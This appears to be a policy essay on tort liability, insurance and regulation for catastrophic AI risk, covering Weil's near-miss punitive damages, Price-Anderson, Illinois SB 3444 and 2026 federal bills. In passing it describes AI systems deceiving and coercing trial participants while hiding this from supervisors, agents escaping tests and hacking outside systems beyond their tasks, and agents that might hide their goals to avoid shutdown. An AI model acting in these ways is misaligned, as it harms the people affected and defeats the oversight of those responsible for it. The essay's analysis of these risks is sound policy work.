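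Economists have found cases in which judgment-proof firms, which cannot pay the full damages they owe, take too much care, because a firm that goes bankrupt would have lost the money it spent on safety anyway. With a 1-in-1,000 risk, this effect lowers the firm's cost of safety by only 0.1 percent. *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* argues that the effect can never lead to excessive care when a precaution reduces only the size of the harm.

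The firm will also take on projects it should abandon. Shavell (2005) showed that people whose assets are smaller than the harm they might cause engage in risky activities too often. If the project behind the $10 trillion risk earned $3 billion a year, it would cost society $7 billion more than it brought in, but the firm would still make a large profit. It could increase that profit slightly by moving the project into a subsidiary with $5 billion in assets, which would normally cut its expected liability to $5 million.

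Managers have other reasons to be careful. A bankruptcy could end their careers, and a large enough disaster could kill them. But a manager values her own life the same whether the disaster also kills a thousand people or 8 billion. Competition also weakens this motive. As Friedman points out, a firm that moves computing power from building models to making them safe can fall behind rivals that do not. A manager who expects a rival to run the same risk anyway may see little benefit in holding back.

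### When no court, claimant or defendant survives

A firm worth $10 trillion could pay for the disaster in the example, so damages fail to deter there because the firm has too little money. No matter how rich a firm is, its expected liability for causing extinction is zero, because nobody would be left to sue.

Many disasters would fall between these two cases. Much of an AI company's value comes from expected future sales, and a disaster that closed banks and power stations would destroy many of them. A firm worth $100 billion the day before might be worth very little by the time the courts reopened, so even $0.1 billion probably overstates its expected liability.

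Compulsory insurance or a state guarantee could increase the money available after a survivable disaster, but neither would help after extinction. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) notes that governments are also judgment-proof against existential risks.

### How American courts would treat a large AI accident

Courts could already make AI companies pay for many accidents when the companies can afford the damages. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, imagine researchers who ask a model to write a computer worm to test its abilities. The worm escapes and damages millions of machines around the world. The owners could plausibly sue the company for negligence because it failed to contain the test.

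The owners' case would be harder if the company had released the model and a criminal had used it to write the worm. Courts tend not to hold a company liable for a crime it could not have foreseen. AI companies have publicly warned about this kind of misuse, so they would struggle to call it unforeseeable. However, some courts have protected gun makers even from suits over foreseeable misuse, and might treat AI developers the same way.

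A plaintiff suing for negligence must also identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the harm, and deciding not to build the system does not count. If nobody knows how to make a system safe, the company that builds it may owe nothing. Strict liability would close this gap. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Weil compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, which already carry strict liability. Courts could extend this rule to AI, but van der Merwe and colleagues say courts are reluctant to add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities. Courts also seldom apply the rule to dangerous objects after the maker has sold them.

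Judges sometimes limit liability for the largest accidents because they consider an "enormous" or "indeterminate" bill unfair. A firm might then owe less than it could pay, which would further weaken its incentive to be careful.

### Weil's charge for near misses

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes collecting damages before a catastrophe happens. When an AI system causes a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk. These damages would be available under strict liability, so the plaintiff would not have to prove that the company was malicious or reckless.

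*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. The system cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The court finds that using the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of an uninsurable catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each of the hundred participants receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

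Weil's general formula for one plaintiff's punitive damages is:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

- **S** is the plaintiff's share of the punitive damages.
- **N** is the total expected harm that no court could in practice make the defendant pay for.
- **CP** is the plaintiff's compensatory damages.
- **CT** is the total expected harm that courts could make the defendant pay for.
- **EP** is the elasticity of the uninsurable risk with respect to the plaintiff's injury. If precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected harm also halve the uninsurable risk, EP is 1. If they reduce that risk by only 10 percent, EP is 0.2.
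- **EA** is the average elasticity for all the harms in CT.

Because of the elasticities, most of the money goes to accidents that share a cause with the catastrophe. Suppose the $100 billion firm sells AI agents, and N is the $10 billion a year from the earlier example. Its agents cause two kinds of smaller accident. Some escape from tests and break into other people's computers, causing an expected $100 million of harm a year, with an elasticity of 1. Others make bookkeeping mistakes, causing an expected $300 million a year, with an elasticity of 0.2.

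CT is then $400 million, and EA, weighted by expected harm, is 0.4 ((100 × 1 + 300 × 0.2) ÷ 400). For a plaintiff who lost $1 million:

- **In a break-in:** $10 billion × (1 ÷ 400) × (1 ÷ 0.4) = $62.5 million
- **Through a bookkeeping mistake:** $10 billion × (1 ÷ 400) × (0.2 ÷ 0.4) = $12.5 million

Across all plaintiffs, the expected punitive damages come to $10 billion a year, equal to the cost that the firm previously ignored. If the firm buys the $1 billion precaution and courts recognise that it has halved the risk, N falls to $5 billion. The firm saves $5 billion in expected punitive damages, so the precaution is well worth buying.

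The formula divides by expected harm, not the harm that occurred, which can greatly change the award. In the clinical trial example, Weil divides $2 billion among the actual victims. That gives the company the right incentive only if the failure was certain. If the chance of failure was 1 in 10, the company's expected payment would be only $200 million. To correct for this, the court would have to award ten times the $2 billion, or $200 million to each participant.

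The judgment-proof problem therefore returns when punishable accidents are rare. If the agent firm had one in only one year out of 20, the award would have to be $200 billion ($10 billion ÷ 0.05), twice what the firm is worth. The firm could pay the full award only if such accidents happened in at least one year out of ten, which is 100 times as often as the disaster. In general, the ratio of punishable accidents to disasters must be at least as large as the ratio of the disaster's harm to the firm's assets. If each life is worth $10 million, extinction would cost $80 quadrillion, or 800,000 times the firm's assets, so Weil's method could collect in full for it only if punishable accidents were at least 800,000 times as frequent.

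### Are there enough warning accidents?

One of Trout's objections is that accidents correlated with uninsurable risks may be hard to find. This objection was stronger in 2024 than it is now. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that cases of AI agents escaping from tests and hacking outside organisations went from unprecedented to seemingly routine within weeks.

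However, many of these accidents would not lead to a lawsuit. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked an AI agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else. An agent that breaks into a computer to finish a trivial task is a worrying sign, but the person it removed might have lost only $30. At the worked example's rate for break-ins, the punitive damages would be $1,875, which would hardly pay for a lawyer. Class actions or suits by state attorneys general could combine some of these claims.

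The most dangerous systems might not cause warning accidents at all. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research, told a Senate hearing on September 30, 2026 that capable but misaligned agents could hide their goals to avoid being shut down and could become "competent schemers" (LaCasse, *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*). Courts would have nothing to punish if a system behaved well until it could no longer be stopped. Weil accepts that his method fails if companies expect few warning accidents, though in 2024 he doubted this was likely. The incidents of 2026 support his view for current systems, but they are much weaker evidence about systems capable enough to hide their intentions.

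Companies might also prevent the smaller harms that serve as warnings without making the disaster less likely. Suppose the agent firm installs a cheap filter that stops 90 percent of break-ins but leaves the risk of disaster unchanged. Its compensation payments fall by $90 million a year, but its expected punitive damages under Weil's formula stay the same, because N is still $10 billion and fewer victims now share it. If the elasticities also stay the same, a victim who loses $1 million in a break-in receives about $143 million instead of $62.5 million.

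Weil's proposal for punitive damages works well as long as some punishable accidents still happen and the firm can pay for them. A firm that eliminates these accidents pays no punitive damages, even if the disaster remains just as likely. A firm that makes them very rare also benefits, because the correct award may exceed its assets. Firms could also try to hide accidents, which is a reason to combine the proposal with reporting duties like those in SB 53.

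### Can a jury put a price on a disaster that did not happen?

Trout also expects courts' estimates to be improvised and to vary widely. Weil suggests that experts could test a model and estimate, for each way it might cause a catastrophe, the chance that it is able to and the chance that it would if it were able. If those chances are 5 percent and 2 percent, the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, and a $10 trillion catastrophe adds $10 billion to N. But if each estimate could be three times too high or too low, the correct addition could be anywhere from about $1 billion to $90 billion.

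Juries could disagree about N without ruining the incentive. If half of all juries put N at $2 billion and half at $18 billion, the average would still be $10 billion, and a firm that cared only about its average costs would take the right precautions. The bigger problem is that juries might not notice precautions. A firm that halves its risk saves nothing by doing so if juries award the same amount against it as against a firm that has not.

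Weil replies that every policy needs some estimate of the risk, and that a jury has an advantage over a regulator because it has seen how the system failed. His own rules limit this advantage, because they define N as the expected harm a reasonable person would have estimated when the company decided to train or release the system. The accident can help experts choose which dangers to examine, but the court may not treat it as a reason to raise the estimated probability.

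A regulator can also often manage with a less precise estimate. The $1 billion precaution is worthwhile whenever N exceeds $2 billion, as it does across nearly all of the range from $1 billion to $90 billion. A regulator could reasonably require the precaution without choosing a number within that range, but a jury would have to choose one.

Trout also has a practical worry that such uncertain awards would send companies a weak signal, so they might invest in lawyers instead of safety. The firm in the example would probably invest in both. If its lawyers persuaded juries to award only 30 percent of the correct amount, the precaution would cost $1 billion and still save $1.5 billion. The firm would stop buying it only if the lawyers got awards below 20 percent of the correct amount.

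Like McKinnon's proposed crime, negligence law can discourage companies from investigating risks. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest two solutions, strict liability and a law that requires companies to investigate and document risks. The second would work better here because Weil's version of N depends partly on what the company knew. Even under strict liability, an alarming internal forecast could increase the company's punitive damages by billions of dollars.

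### The constitutional obstacle

Dropping the requirement of malice or recklessness would also greatly change the law of punitive damages, and Trout doubts that the change could be confined to AI. He also thinks the awards might violate the Due Process Clause of the US Constitution.

Each participant in Weil's clinical trial would receive 200 times as much in punitive damages as in compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few awards much above a single-digit multiple would be constitutional. At nine times compensation, the company would pay $90 million in punitive damages instead of $2 billion. *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) may be a bigger obstacle, because the Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the case. Nearly everyone threatened by the catastrophe Weil describes is outside the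 case.

The best precedent for Weil is *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993). The Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost its victim millions. But TXO had acted in bad faith, and the potential victim was a party to the case.

Weil acknowledges "formidable barriers" but argues that legislation could overcome them. A statute could remove the requirement of malice and give companies advance notice of the size of the awards, but it couldn't remove the constitutional limits. Legislators who wanted to charge companies for uninsurable risks might do better with a fee that didn't depend on a lawsuit. Trout proposes a version in which developers pay the government for indemnity at a price based on their risk.

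### Should liability lead or fill gaps?

In 2024 the online publication Lawfare ran a debate about how much AI policy should rely on liability. Van der Merwe and colleagues argued that liability should fill gaps until proper regulation exists, and then support that regulation. Weil replied that liability should come first, with regulation filling the gaps.

Both sides think existing law deters very large harms too little, but they disagree about who is better at deciding how much safety is enough. Weil's case rests on what companies know. Nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe, so a regulator cannot simply write the right rules. A company that expected to pay for all its risks would look for new precautions, whereas a regulator can mostly require only precautions that already exist. Strict liability would also spare courts from deciding what counts as reasonable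 care in a highly technical field.

Van der Merwe and colleagues accept some of this. They think courts can adapt to new technology faster than regulators in some respects, and that companies may find it harder to influence many courts than one agency. But they point out that a lawsuit can take years or decades, and that most cases settle without creating new law. Weil answers that legislators should announce the liability rules in advance, because companies change their behaviour when they expect to pay.

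Liability also relies on companies to judge their own risks. If ten companies consider releasing similar models, the most optimistic is the most likely to go ahead, and it may be optimistic because it has made a mistake. Van der Merwe and colleagues see this as a strong reason for rules that apply whatever a company believes. Weil would require liability insurance, so that an insurer would also have to find the model acceptably safe. He concedes that this is partly a form of advance regulation.

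They also disagree about innovation. Strict liability could discourage a company from releasing a model whose benefits to the public exceed its risks, because the company pays for all the harm but receives only part of the benefit. Weil would keep the liability and subsidise the benefits separately. This makes sense in theory, but Congress would have to identify the valuable projects, and Weil thinks regulators handle much the same problem badly.

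Some risks fall outside liability altogether. *The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024) gives the example of a developer that publishes details of its model that help weaker rivals catch up. The leading companies then rush and take less care, and one of them causes an accident. No court would hold the first developer responsible. Liability also does little to restrain governments, which are often immune from lawsuits, or foreign companies with few assets in the country where the harm occurs.

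Weil has the better argument for accidents that companies can pay for, where liability rewards precautions that no regulator has thought of. For uninsurable risks, his method needs frequent warning accidents, juries that notice precautions, and constitutional doctrines that the Supreme Court has not adopted. A regulator can require a shutdown system without any of these. Regulation should therefore be the main safeguard against the largest harms, even if regulators sometimes choose the wrong precautions.

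### Making rivals pay

Friedman suggested "shared residual liability" in 2025. If one frontier AI company caused a catastrophe and could not pay for it, the others would have to cover the rest, with riskier companies paying larger shares. He modelled the idea on the associations that American states use to pay an insolvent insurer's customers.

Suppose there are five companies worth $100 billion each, and one of them runs the 1-in-1,000 risk of causing $10 trillion in harm. Courts could now collect $500 billion from the five together. The industry's expected liability would be $0.5 billion a year instead of $0.1 billion, but the expected harm would still be 20 times larger. The $1 billion precaution would reduce the companies' combined expected liability by $0.25 billion, so they still wouldn't buy it. If each company were worth $1 trillion, the reduction would be $2.5 billion, giving them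 good reason to insist on the precaution.

The other companies would have to insist that the risky company take more care, because sharing the damages doesn't increase what that company itself can lose. Friedman hopes they would watch each other and jointly develop and share safety techniques. They are probably better than a government agency at recognising a dangerous training run. But rivals that agree on how fast or how cautiously to develop AI could break antitrust law. Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired the September hearing, firmly rejected an antitrust exemption for AI companies.

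Friedman's suggested formula for measuring risk also needs improvement. It uses factors such as computing power and AI revenue, which measure a company's size better than its caution, so a company that spent heavily on safety might not pay a smaller share. A catastrophe that wrecked the economy could also bankrupt all five companies at once.

### The liability proposals of autumn 2026

Congress began to consider AI liability more seriously after that summer's hacking incidents. The main federal law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, is hard to apply to them. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, and no human at OpenAI told its agents to attack Hugging Face. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the September hearing that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the incident would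 make them read like a criminal indictment. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, told Johnson that he would not look to the existing law for charges. The lawyer Elimu Kajunju argued that companies could no longer claim ignorance after several such hacks.

On October 1, Hawley, a Republican, and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the hacking law. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) reports that developers would face civil and criminal liability if they failed to take reasonable precautions when they knew or should have known that an agent could hack. People who used an agent would be liable if they knew it would recklessly cause damage by hacking. Murphy said executives could go to prison.

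The threat of prison does not depend on how much money the defendant has, so it could deter managers whose company could not pay the damages it owed. But prison is also limited as a deterrent, since nobody can serve more than one lifetime and nobody could be imprisoned after extinction. The bill would, however, cover the kind of small incidents that Weil wants to use as warnings.

Ohm recommended going further, by giving victims of AI hacking a right to sue under the same law and imposing strict liability for serious injuries and deaths. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley's fellow Republicans on the subcommittee were more worried about competition with China. Weil has a similar concern, that strict rules in one country may move AI development to another. He suggests treaties under which each country would enforce the other's judgments,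 but doubts that this is feasible between the United States and China.

Other bills would make ordinary suits easier. The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley introduced with Democratic senator Dick Durbin in 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let victims sue under federal law, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*. Classifying AI systems as products would settle the question that *Garcia v. Character Technologies* left open. In the House, Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026).

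Senate negotiators were discussing a "duty of care" for AI developers. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the commerce secretary could ask a company to prove it was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws.

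None of the liability bills, as their sponsors have described them, would charge a company for a disaster it narrowly avoided. If a developer's agents caused $1 million of damage, the victims would receive the same compensation whether or not those agents could have caused $10 trillion. The duty of care is more promising for the largest harms, because the government could demand precautions before any accident.

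## Should liability be limited when the possible harm is very large?

Most of the liability bills Congress considered in 2026 would make AI companies pay more. For some dangerous industries, legislators have instead limited what a company can owe, so each victim of a very large accident may receive less than the victim of a small one. Nuclear power is the longest-running American example.

### How the Price-Anderson Act pays for an accident

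In the 1950s Congress wanted private companies to build nuclear power stations, but insurers would cover only $60 million per plant. The companies said they would withdraw unless Congress limited their liability. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to buy the private insurance, added $500 million of government money, and freed everyone from liability above the total of $560 million. Congress later replaced the government's share with contributions from the industry, and in 2024 it extended the Act to the end of 2065.

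Compensation for an accident today would come from three sources in turn:

1. **The operator's insurance.** The operator of a large reactor must carry $500 million of cover for each site.
2. **A pool from the whole industry.** Every operator owes up to about $166 million for each of its reactors, wherever the accident happened, in instalments of at most about $25 million a year.
3. **Congress.** It has promised to take whatever action it finds necessary to compensate the public, but has not committed any particular sum.

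With about 95 reactors in the scheme, the first two sources come to roughly $16 billion, which is the cap on liability.

The Act also channels claims to the operator. A victim can still sue the company that made a faulty valve, but the operator's insurance and the pool cover that company too. In most other countries with nuclear power, only the operator is legally liable. Either way, suppliers need no nuclear insurance of their own, and victims don't have to work out which contractor made the mistake. If the Nuclear Regulatory Commission declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", the operator gives up most of its defences, so victims need not prove that anyone was careless.

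### Why the Supreme Court allowed the cap

An environmental group, a labour union and forty people who lived near two planned power stations in the Carolinas challenged the cap as unconstitutional, and the trial judge agreed. He thought it encouraged carelessness and took away victims' right to full damages without giving them anything comparable in return.

The Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978). It treated the cap as ordinary economic regulation, which needs only a rational purpose, and Congress's wish to encourage private nuclear power was enough. Experts had told Congress that an accident costing more than $560 million was extremely unlikely. The Court rejected the argument that the cap would make operators careless, because operators still had to meet licensing rules and a serious accident could bankrupt them.

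The Court left open whether the Constitution requires Congress to give victims something in return for a lost right to sue. It thought the Price-Anderson Act gave them enough in any case: a guaranteed fund, fewer defences for the operator and the promise of further help. Without the Act, a utility might run out of money early and leave later claimants with nothing. The ruling establishes that Congress may choose a cap of this kind, but does not settle whether it should.

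### Three Mile Island and Fukushima

Nine months after the ruling, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The governor advised pregnant women and small children nearby to leave, and within days the insurers were paying evacuated families' living expenses. In 1981 the insurers settled a class action for $25 million, most of it for lost business and wages and $5 million of it for a public health fund.

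People who blamed radiation for their illnesses fared worse. The Commission decided that the accident was not an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, so the operator kept its legal defences. About 2,000 people sued, and in 1996 a judge ruled against them because they lacked evidence of high enough doses. The insurers paid about $71 million in all, including legal costs, without drawing on the industry pool. The scheme paid quickly for losses that were easy to prove, but it has never had to cover losses anywhere near the cap.

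Japan's law also makes nuclear operators liable without proof of fault, but it sets no upper limit. In March 2011, a tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi. Their operator, TEPCO, had the required cover of ¥120 billion, about $1.5 billion at the time. It has since paid more than ¥11 trillion in compensation, roughly $70 billion, or over four times the American cap on liability.

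TEPCO could pay this only because the government kept it from going bankrupt. The state advanced the money through a new public body and took control of the company in 2012. Japan's other nuclear operators are helping to repay the state, partly with money from electricity bills. In 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four former executives to pay the company ¥13 trillion, more than any individual could pay, but a higher court overturned the order in 2025. Unlimited liability got the victims more money than a cap would have, but most of it came from people who had no say in how TEPCO ran its reactors.

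### Is the cap a subsidy?

Critics call the American cap a subsidy because somebody else bears any damage above it. Suppose a reactor has a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of an accident costing $100 billion. Of that, $84 billion is above the cap, so the subsidy is worth $840,000 a year ($84 billion ÷ 100,000). If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the subsidy is $8.4 million. Published estimates also vary widely. The economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put the subsidy at about $22 million per reactor per year, Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected this to about $2.3 million, and the Congressional Budget Office estimated about $600,000 in 2008.

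Defenders reply that the Act gives victims money they could not otherwise collect. Without the Act, if a utility worth $10 billion caused the $100 billion accident, victims could collect only about $10.5 billion, including the utility's insurance. Under the Act, they would receive $16 billion. They might wait for some of it, because the pool would take nearly seven years to fill at the maximum yearly rate unless the government advanced the money.

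But the extra money comes from the insurance and the pool, and the cap adds nothing to either. Congress could keep both and also let victims claim the utility's own $10 billion, for a total of about $26 billion. Germany has combined unlimited liability with compulsory cover of €2.5 billion. The best defence of the cap is political, since companies might never have accepted the pool without it. That was plausible in 1957, when the industry did not yet exist, but it is less plausible for plants that have run profitably for decades.

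A liability cap does the most harm when the company could pay much more than the cap. *Addressing Catastrophic Risks*, by the economists Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2012), points out that American law then capped an offshore driller's liability for an oil spill at $75 million unless it had been grossly negligent or otherwise reckless. BP did not rely on the cap after its 2010 spill in the Gulf of Mexico, and the disaster cost it more than $60 billion in clean-up, fines and compensation. Liability can deter a company that is able to pay that much, and the cap would have removed most of the deterrent.

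Price-Anderson's pool does little to deter carelessness either. A company with two reactors would owe it at most $332 million whether it caused the accident or just belonged to the same industry. Friedman's proposal to make AI companies cover each other's damages improves on this by charging riskier companies more. Shared liability does give nuclear operators a reason to watch one another, and after Three Mile Island they set up an institute to inspect each other's plants. But an operator stands to lose mainly its reactor. Cleaning up Three Mile Island cost about $1 billion, roughly 14 times what the insurers paid out. An AI developer whose model helps somebody make a weapon might lose none of its own property, so a cap on its damages would remove a larger share of its reasons to be careful than a cap does for a nuclear operator.

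### Illinois SB 3444

Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, in the Illinois legislature in February 2026. The bill would have removed a developer's liability for "critical harms" altogether instead of capping it. A critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to come either from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from something a model did without meaningful human intervention that would be a crime if a person did it.

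To qualify, the developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. It also had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a report summarising its risk assessments. The protocol had to describe the company's tests and safeguards, but the bill set no standard for their quality. A company could also satisfy the bill by complying with another state's similar framework, so a developer that already followed California's SB 53 would probably have gained the immunity without doing anything new.

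OpenAI supported SB 3444. A spokesperson said the approach reduced the risk of serious harm while still getting the technology to people and businesses (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). A better argument for immunity is the familiar one that strict liability could keep a useful model off the market. Congress accepted similar reasoning for emergency vaccines, whose makers are immune from nearly all lawsuits except those for wilful misconduct. But Congress also set up a fund for people seriously injured by those vaccines (though it has paid very few claims), and regulators review the vaccines before anyone receives them. The bill offered victims no fund and required no outside review.

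SB 3444 also required no insurance. Price-Anderson directs claims towards the company with the most insurance, whereas SB 3444 would have directed them away from the developer and towards other parties, such as a hospital that had used the model. The Supreme Court's reasons for upholding the nuclear cap would therefore have given SB 3444 little support.

Anthropic opposed SB 3444, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Law professor Anat Lior told Munis that companies engaged in highly dangerous activities are typically liable whatever their state of mind, and that intent would be very hard to prove. The Secure AI Project, which campaigned against the bill, said that 90 percent of the Illinois residents it polled opposed exempting AI companies from liability, according to Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026). The question, as the group described it, did not mention the conditions that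 companies would have to meet, so the poll measures opinion on immunity in general more than on this bill.

Anthropic backed a rival bill, SB 3261, which Senator Mary Edly-Allen had filed a day earlier. It would have required public safety plans and provided for incident reports, outside audits, whistleblower protections and civil penalties, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3261* (2026). Munis reports that it would have made developers liable when a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

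In May OpenAI changed its position, telling the Illinois Senate that it did "not support the liability safe harbor" and had backed SB 3444 for its contribution to consistent national standards, according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*. Both companies then endorsed SB 315, a successor to SB 3261. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, warning against allowing "a handful of actors to evade accountability" (Dougherty 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). SB 3444 missed its committee deadline on May 22, and the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) records no action since. The bill will lapse when the legislature's term ends in January 2027.

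Illinois's SB 315 left liability roughly where it was. It relies on the state to enforce its reporting and audit rules and gives victims no new right to sue, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. It also doesn't take away the rights they already have.

### Damages for 99 deaths and none for 100

SB 3444 would have left ordinary law in place below its threshold. Suppose a developer carelessly, but not recklessly, releases an agent that sabotages medical equipment, and damages are $10 million per death.

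| Deaths | Owed under ordinary negligence law | Owed under SB 3444 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 million | $10 million |
| 99 | $990 million | $990 million |
| 100 | $1 billion | Nothing |
| 10,000 | $100 billion, or as much as the developer has | Nothing |

The hundredth death would save the developer $990 million, so its lawyers would try to prove in court that the disaster was larger than the victims' lawyers claimed.

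The effect on safety spending would matter more. Suppose the developer can afford only one of two safeguards. The first prevents an accident that would kill 50 people, the second prevents one that would kill 500, and each accident has a 1% chance of happening each year. Under ordinary law, the first safeguard saves the company $5 million a year in expected damages and the second saves $50 million. Under SB 3444, the first would still save $5 million, but the second would save nothing. A company that considered only its legal costs would buy the first, although the second would protect ten times as many people.

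SB 3444 would in effect have started the judgment-proof problem at $1 billion, a sum the largest developers could afford.

Unlike California's rule, the bill also didn't require a critical harm to come from a single incident. A developer facing suits over 100 separate deaths might have argued that together they were one critical harm, and so avoided liability for all of them. This could have affected the chatbot cases, because encouraging someone to kill themselves can be a crime. A court might have rejected the argument, but the definition didn't clearly rule it out.

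### Strict, exclusive and limited liability

Trout, who objected to Weil's punitive damages, argues in a companion paper that the law should adapt the nuclear model to AI by making developers strictly and exclusively liable for AI catastrophes, largely because they can prevent them most cheaply. Victims would not have to decide whether to sue the developer, the cloud provider or the business that used the model. Developers would be liable only up to a limit and would have to carry insurance up to that amount. The rule would cover accidents that caused a catastrophe or easily could have.

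Exclusive liability gives other parties less reason to be careful. A hospital that ignores the developer's warnings and gives an agent control of its ventilators, for example, would owe nothing. Viscusi and Zeckhauser also want a single firm to be responsible, but they would let it recover part of the money from its contractors under agreements made beforehand. AI developers could write similar terms into contracts with large business customers, but this would be much harder with millions of individual users or with strangers who download a model's published weights.

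Limiting liability is harder to justify. Insurers need to know the most they might have to pay, but the insurance policy can set that maximum even if the company's liability is unlimited. If a developer worth $500 billion has $10 billion of cover, a legal limit of $10 billion protects its shareholders at the expense of its victims.

### When does insurance make companies safer?

Insurance can also make companies less careful, since the insurer pays for their accidents. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, gives two conditions for insurance to make a company more careful instead. The company must have been taking too little care without insurance, and the insurer's efforts to correct this must outweigh the carelessness its cover encourages.

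Suppose a company with $100 million in assets runs a 1-in-100 risk each year of causing $1 billion in harm, and a precaution costing $2 million a year would halve the risk. Without insurance, the precaution saves the company only $0.5 million a year, because it can lose at most $100 million. An insurer covering the full $1 billion would save $5 million a year in expected claims. It could offer to cut the premium by $4 million if the company took the precaution, and both would gain. But if the insurer could not tell whether the company had taken the precaution, the premium would stay the same and the company would have no financial reason to take it.

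Trout thinks insurance has the most potential to help with catastrophes that harm strangers. Customers may stop buying a product that injures them, but market pressure is much weaker when a company's model helps someone attack people who never used it. Insurers can respond by inspecting the company, paying for safety research, refusing cover or lobbying for stricter rules. They can also fail, for example by underpricing risks to win business or by rewarding companies for formal compliance rather than safety.

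For frontier AI, Trout recommends requiring developers to buy insurance that covers only catastrophes and has high limits, preferably from one specialised insurer or from a mutual, an insurer that its customers own together. The law would bar a developer from relying on an insurer that it alone owned, because its own money would still be at risk and nobody independent would check its safety. With a single insurer, no competitor could win business by checking developers less carefully. But a mutual owned by four or five developers might be lenient with its members, and an insurer with no competitors could stop a company from operating by refusing to cover it, a power that legislators normally give to a public agency. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI insurance, although it did not fund the research.

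Ordinary insurers have been moving away from AI risks. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general business liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader "absolute" exclusion for several types of professional cover. Insurers worry especially that a fault in one widely used model could cause many losses at once. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, which is less than the operator of a single nuclear site must carry.

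AI may still be insurable despite these exclusions. American home insurance policies also exclude nuclear accidents, which insurers cover through a joint pool instead. That pool developed alongside a law that made clear who would be liable and required operators to buy cover. Trout doubts that a specialised AI insurer would appear without similar help.

### Charging for the harm nobody can insure

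Trout would make the government the insurer of last resort for harm above the insured amount, and charge developers a fee before they train a model above a certain size. Nuclear operators once paid the government for similar protection, but their fee depended only on a plant's maximum power output, so running the plant more safely did not lower it. Trout recommends a fee that rises with the computing power used in training, adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms. This fee would have the same flaw unless it also fell for developers with better safeguards.

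To estimate the risk, a government agency would regularly survey experts, most of them from outside the companies. Nobody can check their answers against a record of past AI catastrophes, so Trout would pay them using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method the psychologist Dražen Prelec invented. Each expert gives an estimate and also predicts how the other experts will answer. Answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted earn a bonus:

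Information score = log(actual share giving the answer ÷ predicted share)

Suppose 30 percent of experts put the chance of a certain disaster at 1 in 1,000. If the group had predicted that 15 percent would say so, the answer scores log 2, or about 0.7. If the group had predicted 60 percent, the answer scores about −0.7. People who hold a view tend to expect more agreement with it than others do, so experts usually score highest by answering honestly, provided they expect most others to do the same. Developers would gain from understating the risk, so Trout suggests ignoring a company's own answers when setting its fee. The method cannot correct an error that nearly all the experts share.

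The fees would help pay for safety research through a matching formula. For each project, the government would add the square roots of the companies' contributions, square the sum, and top up the project's funding to that amount. If one company gave $4 million, the project would receive no top-up. If four companies gave $1 million each, it would receive $16 million, $12 million of it from the government. The formula favours research that several companies find useful, which each would otherwise leave the others to fund. It also gives companies a reason to split one contribution among friendly partners, so the government would have to police collusion.

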